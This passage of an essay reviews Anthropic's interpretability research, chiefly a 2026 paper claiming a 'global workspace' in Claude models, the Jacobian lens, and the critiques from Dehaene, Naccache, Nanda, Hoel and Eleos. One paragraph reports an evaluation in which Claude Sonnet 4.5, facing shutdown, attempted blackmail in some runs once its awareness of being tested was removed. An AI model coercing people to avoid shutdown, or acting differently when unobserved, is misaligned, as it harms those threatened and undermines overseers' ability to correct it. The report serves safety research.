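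A third piece explains an earlier result more plainly, though it could easily be mistaken for a correction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025), Olah returned to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The team couldn't yet extract features when they wrote that paper, so they described parts of a model by the eigenvalues of products of matrices. Positive eigenvalues were a sign that an attention head (a component that moves information between words) was copying. Olah now explains that a copying head turns a feature for something in the input into a feature for outputting it. In a table with the input features along one side and the output features along the other, the large numbers fall on the diagonal, which gives the table positive eigenvalues.

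The update, written four years later, distills the old claims in Olah and Carter's sense without withdrawing any of them. The clearer version makes it easier to see what the eigenvalues were a proxy for.

### The case for looking

Olah and Jermyn published their defense of qualitative evidence before most of these criticisms. They call the intricate patterns they look for the "signal of structure", and their first example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. The drawings would be convincing even if Hooke had left out hundreds of dull specimens, because no microscope could produce cells by accident. They describe this as an informal counterpart of statistical significance, for cases where nobody knows in advance what to test.

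The random networks are a hard test of this idea. A feature that is active only on "tasks", in passage after passage, is not noise. Since the network has learned nothing, the structure must come from the text and from the fixed way the network represents each word. Olah and Jermyn's rule allows for this, because it requires considering every possible source of a pattern before crediting the network. But the rule doesn't specify which sources to consider. Looking harder at a trained network's features won't reveal what a random one would have produced, so applying the rule here meant training another autoencoder.

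The same experiments support their distrust of summary statistics. In Heap and colleagues' tests, the automatic scores were nearly the same for trained and random versions of the largest model, but anyone who read the passages could see that the random network's features were mostly about single words. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023 when they inspected the features of their scrambled network.

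A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, not from what the rest of the model does with them. The best evidence for the 2023 features came from intervening on the model. When Bricken and colleagues forced the Arabic feature to stay on, the model started writing Arabic script, which correlations in the text can't explain. This supports the claim that the model uses the feature, but it doesn't establish that the dictionary has found the model's own units. In Korznikov's test of targeted edits, the partly random dictionaries did as well as the trained ones.

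Bricken and colleagues published their random baseline with the paper in October 2023. Heap and colleagues followed about 15 months later with larger models, and Korznikov and colleagues followed in February 2026. All three groups had to train new autoencoders. Olah's note on unfaithful transcoders, which appeared a little over four months after the Claude study, also used new experiments, on toy networks. Goodfire drew its graph with Anthropic's open-source display software but trained its own transcoder to produce the data. Neither of the two original pages opens with a notice about this later work. The team published its later doubts on the same website, but in separate notes that a reader has to know to look for.

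## The 2026 global workspace paper: invited reviews and outside criticism

Before Anthropic's researchers published a bolder paper in July 2026, they asked outside experts to write public commentaries on it. They shared drafts early enough for the experts' criticism to change the work.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of concepts that Claude models can report and reason with, alongside much more processing that they can't report. The paper compares this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, specialized systems in the brain do most of their work separately, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace where all these systems can use it.

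Philosophers call this kind of availability "access consciousness" and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

### The Jacobian lens

For each token it reads, a language model passes a list of activations from layer to layer, and the last layer's list determines the next token. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an earlier layer's activations dispose the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

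J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h_ℓ(t), over 1,000 prompts and all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The fraction stands for a table, called a Jacobian, of how much each number in the final layer would change if someone slightly nudged each number in the earlier layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then convert the result to words as the model's last step would:

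word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

W turns final-layer activations into a score for every token, norm rescales them, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across prompts separates a general disposition from an effect specific to one prompt. In an invented example, nudging one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another. Nudging a second direction raises the score by 4 in the first prompt and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction generally disposes the model to say "spider".

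The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and reads earlier layers as if they were the last one. It agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones.

The lens gives every token its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as all the activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They found that it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

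### Swapping a spider for an ant

In one experiment, Claude has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. The researchers measure how much of the spider direction and how much of the ant direction the activations contain, then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. If the amounts were 5 and 1, for example, the swap would be

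new activations = old activations − 4 × spider direction + 4 × ant direction

They do this at every position in the prompt, and Claude's most likely answer changes from 8 to 6.

One figure in the paper shows the lens output at each layer for three such prompts, and the next lists the five most likely next tokens before and after each swap. These examples are chosen successes, but a chart then shows that the swap worked on 54 percent of 50 similar prompts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

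On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number. If the spider direction just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

As a harder control, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied each unspoken concept, which gave them a direction for the concept without using the lens. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

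| What they swapped, on 90 prompts | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens directions | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space (10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from a small part of the concept's representation.

Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

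Swaps also failed often when the researchers applied them to a wider range of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Anthropic's post for general readers simplifies these results. According to the post, a Claude model without its J-space "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions", and recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. In the paper, removing the strongest J-space contents barely changed scores on several tests of knowledge and classification, but it lowered Sonnet's scores on trivia questions, translation and summarization well below those of the smaller Haiku.

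### Two requests from neuroscientists

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper. In late May and early June 2026, they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) uses a different typeface for passages about findings made after its first draft, so readers can see what the exchange changed.

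Dehaene and Naccache first asked for evidence of ignition, the all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. When researchers show people an image so faint that they only sometimes notice it, brain responses to the same image fall into two groups with little in between. They suggested showing a model images of varying contrast. If the model has ignition, the J-space should switch on abruptly, while earlier layers should respond gradually.

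Anthropic's team did something similar with text. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors:

blended input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They tried 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as α rose. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, the activations stayed near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the activations for an individual sentence tended to be near one of the two countries.

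This answers much of the request but differs somewhat from the test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. The blend changes which country is present, not how faint it is, so the experiment shows the model choosing between two interpretations, not whether a weak signal enters the workspace. The sharp switch also appeared in the full activations, most of which lie outside the J-space, and the J-space part only became sharp somewhat sooner. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that abrupt choices may be common in a network's middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache added the new result to their commentary but kept the statement that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

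Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues had reached that number by adding directions until the next one explained no more than a random direction would. Human working memory typically holds three or four items, and Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea.

The team then gave Claude lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words already read at any one time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after Claude had read only the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. So many active directions can represent a single idea, as the neuroscientists had guessed.

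The paper includes this experiment, but two other passages still put the capacity at tens of concepts. A reader who skips the details could easily take away the old estimate.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test in which people have to resist an automatic response, and it led to a finding that nobody had been looking for. The team gave Claude a passage that implied France and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the France direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country.

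### What replicated on open models

Anthropic also invited a review from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had earlier commented on *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) separated four claims. He accepted the scientific claim that models store some intermediate results in a "cognitive space" and the methodological claim that the Jacobian lens finds this space better than the logit lens does. He was somewhat persuaded by the practical claim that the Jacobian lens is useful, for instance in investigating why a model misbehaved. He took no strong position on the philosophical claim that the space resembles a global workspace. He also suspected that some of the evidence about the space's finer structure was ambiguous or wouldn't hold for other models.

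Nanda built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using 25 prompts. He considers the paper's core claims replicated, but the individual results varied a lot.

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognizing the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
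| Changing which item the model names | Weak positive effect |
| Word associations | Low scores, but a success on inspecting examples |
| Two-step facts, like the spider question | Swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme; arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The two-step result matters most because it is the closest to the spider experiment. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", the experiment can't show that the model used France as a step towards the answer. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and involved pairs whose directions were closely related. If so, a model could get Paris by adding a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities, without taking two steps. Anthropic's control had made this explanation unlikely for Claude.

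Nanda says the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may have come from mistakes by his team or from using a weaker model, and either is plausible. But Anthropic's rhyming and arithmetic results were among those he had found hardest to explain away, so some of the most convincing evidence still comes only from models that outsiders can't examine.

He also challenged an experiment on blackmail. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested had suppressed the behavior. Nanda points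 out that the intervention may mainly have stopped the model from writing those words, which would change everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects that test awareness had some real effect. Banning the same words from the output without changing the earlier layers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Other people also began testing the lens. *JLence* is a reproduction written from scratch and run on a Mac, using four small Qwen and Gemma models. *jspace lenses* provides lenses for five open models, along with raw test data. Both make it easier to check the claims on models that anyone can download.

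A commenter on Nanda's review reported testing the practical claim against criteria fixed in advance. The commenter used a published lens for a small Qwen model to try to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the commenter had required. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter counts this as chance, but if chance is 0.5, as it is for most such scores, the interval excludes it. The test gives little reason to prefer the lens to the word-frequency method for this task.

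### Three blocks, or four, or none

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three regions: early layers where the lens shows little of interest, a workspace from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth, and final layers that prepare the next token. Their most striking evidence is a chart that compares every layer with every other. Two layers count as similar if the lens directions are arranged alike in both, for instance with "spider" near "ant" and far from "Tuesday". The chart for Sonnet 4.5 has three blocks.

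Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) writes that the sharp three-part structure is also missing from charts of many open models. Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect made the charts, apparently with Anthropic's code, and Hoel cautions that the analysis is early and not an exact replication.

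The researchers partly concede the point in the paper, writing that the boundaries are more gradual in some models and that "the observed sharpness is exaggerated by layer subsampling". They displayed 25 evenly spaced layers. A change that takes place over four layers looks like a sudden jump on a chart that shows only every fourth layer.

This is the best-supported objection to the data. It weakens the claim that language models in general have a clearly bounded workspace, but it doesn't weaken the swap experiments, which don't require sharp boundaries. Several other measurements on Sonnet 4.5 also changed at about 38 percent of the depth, although most of them used the lens too.

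### Does it deserve the name?

The third invited commentary came from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally. Anthropic published it with the other two in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The Eleos group distinguishes three readings of the paper, each stronger than the one before:

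- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream.** These representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- **A full global workspace.** The stream also connects specialized modules and sends the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. For the full workspace, they note that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Without separate modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

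They also doubt that the evidence shows broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network amplify lens directions unusually strongly. But the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it should pick influential ones even if each has its influence in a different way. And since the lens mostly misses concepts without a single-token name, the model's workspace, if it has one, may hold more than the J-space does. Dehaene and Naccache had the opposite concern, that 25 was too many.

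Butlin and colleagues nonetheless accept the term "global workspace". They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found, but they remain highly uncertain about subjective experience.

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Tait rejects the name "global workspace" because information only moves forward within a single pass through a transformer, so no central space can send it back to earlier layers. Dehaene and Naccache also consider this a key difference from the brain, but think two things may reduce it. Successive layers can do some of the work of repeated processing, and a model reads its own output before producing the next token. Whether the name fits depends on whether feedback is essential to a workspace or only the brain's way of building one. More data about Claude wouldn't settle that, because nobody disputes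 how information moves through the network.

Hoel's main objection is that using the lens this way makes the theory unfalsifiable. To test a theory of consciousness, he argues, researchers must compare what the theory predicts a system is conscious of with what they infer from its reports and behavior. The test is informative only if the two could disagree. But the lens identifies the supposed contents of the workspace by their effect on what the model says, so the prediction and the evidence come from the same source. Hoel calls this strict dependency. He adds that even the cruder logit lens finds much of the same structure.

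This objection is right about the simplest experiments. Gurnee and colleagues say that some connection between the lens and verbal report is expected by construction. The objection is less convincing for the other experiments. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change a number, or that the same kind of swap will leave Spanish prose unaffected. Claude might have done its intermediate reasoning in a format unrelated to any word. One experiment failed on 116 of 192 trials, which shows that it can give unwelcome results.

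However, Gurnee and colleagues could accommodate such results. They suggest that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, a reasoning task that the model could still do after the J-space was removed would count as automatic. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Their account would be easier to refute if they listed the expected results for a new set of tasks before running them.

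Hoel also objects that the researchers exclude the final layers from the workspace, even though activations near the output are the most reportable of all. He quotes their admission that this judgment was "somewhat post-hoc". He finds the paper interesting as work on how reportable information helps with multi-step reasoning, which is close to the scientific claim Nanda accepted. He and Nanda disagree mainly about how important the result is and whether a theory of consciousness should have any part in describing it.

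*J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### What readers could do with the figures

The paper's main interactive display lets readers hover over any layer and word of a prompt to see the lens's results, and follow chosen tokens through the network. In one example, Claude counts to five after being asked to introspect deeply, and words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" appear inside the model but not in its output. Another figure has sliders that change the numbers in an arithmetic problem. A sceptical reader could use them to look for a sum whose intermediate results don't appear in the expected order.

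None of the main objections came from using these controls. Dehaene and Naccache asked for new experiments, Nanda's team built its own lens, and Hoel relied on the text, one chart and someone else's charts of other models. The published chart shows only the model and layers the authors chose. A control for switching from Sonnet to another Claude model, or for showing every layer, would have let readers check the sharp blocks for themselves.

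Readouts were more useful for suggesting ideas. Nanda's team noticed that Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous lines of poetry. When they suppressed those tokens, Qwen missed puns and rhymes more often, though they call this result preliminary. The open tools also go further than the paper's displays, since readers can use the lens on open models on Neuronpedia. The commenter who tested it as a detector used a lens from there. Moving sliders can't settle whether a transformer needs feedback to have a workspace, or whether the theory is falsifiable.

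Hoel worries that "press releases or pretty graphics" will decide what people believe about AI consciousness. The earlier experiments on brain images give some reason to doubt that pictures alone persuade readers so easily. But the paper's title may suggest consciousness more strongly than its figures do, especially to someone who reads only the announcement.

### Reviewers the authors chose

Dehaene and Naccache asked for the blended-country and word-list experiments before publication, and the paper includes them. The reviewers couldn't have got these results later, since outsiders can't run new tests inside Claude. Anthropic also released code for the lens and the prompts from the main experiments, so Nanda's team and others could try the method elsewhere.

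The choice of reviewers still favored the authors. Dehaene and Naccache had reason to welcome evidence that their theory applies to a new kind of system, and they called the finding a landmark. (Dehaene disclosed that he used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.) The Eleos researchers had called for this kind of research. Nanda had no stake in the theory but already believed that something like the cognitive space existed. In Distill's 2019 discussion, by contrast, two commenters were initially sceptical of the paper's main claim.

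Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 people for comments on earlier versions, but only seven of them wrote the published commentaries. The other 16 include Michael Graziano, whose attention schema theory is a rival account of consciousness. Readers can't tell what these 16 objected to or whether the authors took their advice. The review would have been more convincing if it had included one commentary by someone who thought the comparison with a workspace was mistaken.

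The invited reviewers still raised the missing modules, the lack of feedback, the blurred layers and the failed replications, and the Eleos group's worry about how the lens selects directions is close to Hoel's. Choosing friendly reviewers seems to have affected the overall verdict more than it affected which weaknesses they listed.

The invited reviewers found weaknesses in the paper before publication by reading drafts, and Nanda also ran new experiments. Hoel published his criticism after the paper came out. The original page contains the experiments added for Dehaene and Naccache and the admissions about the layer boundaries that Hoel quotes. But Nanda's failed replications and the Eleos group's three readings appear only in the separate commentaries. The title still states without qualification that these representations form a global workspace.
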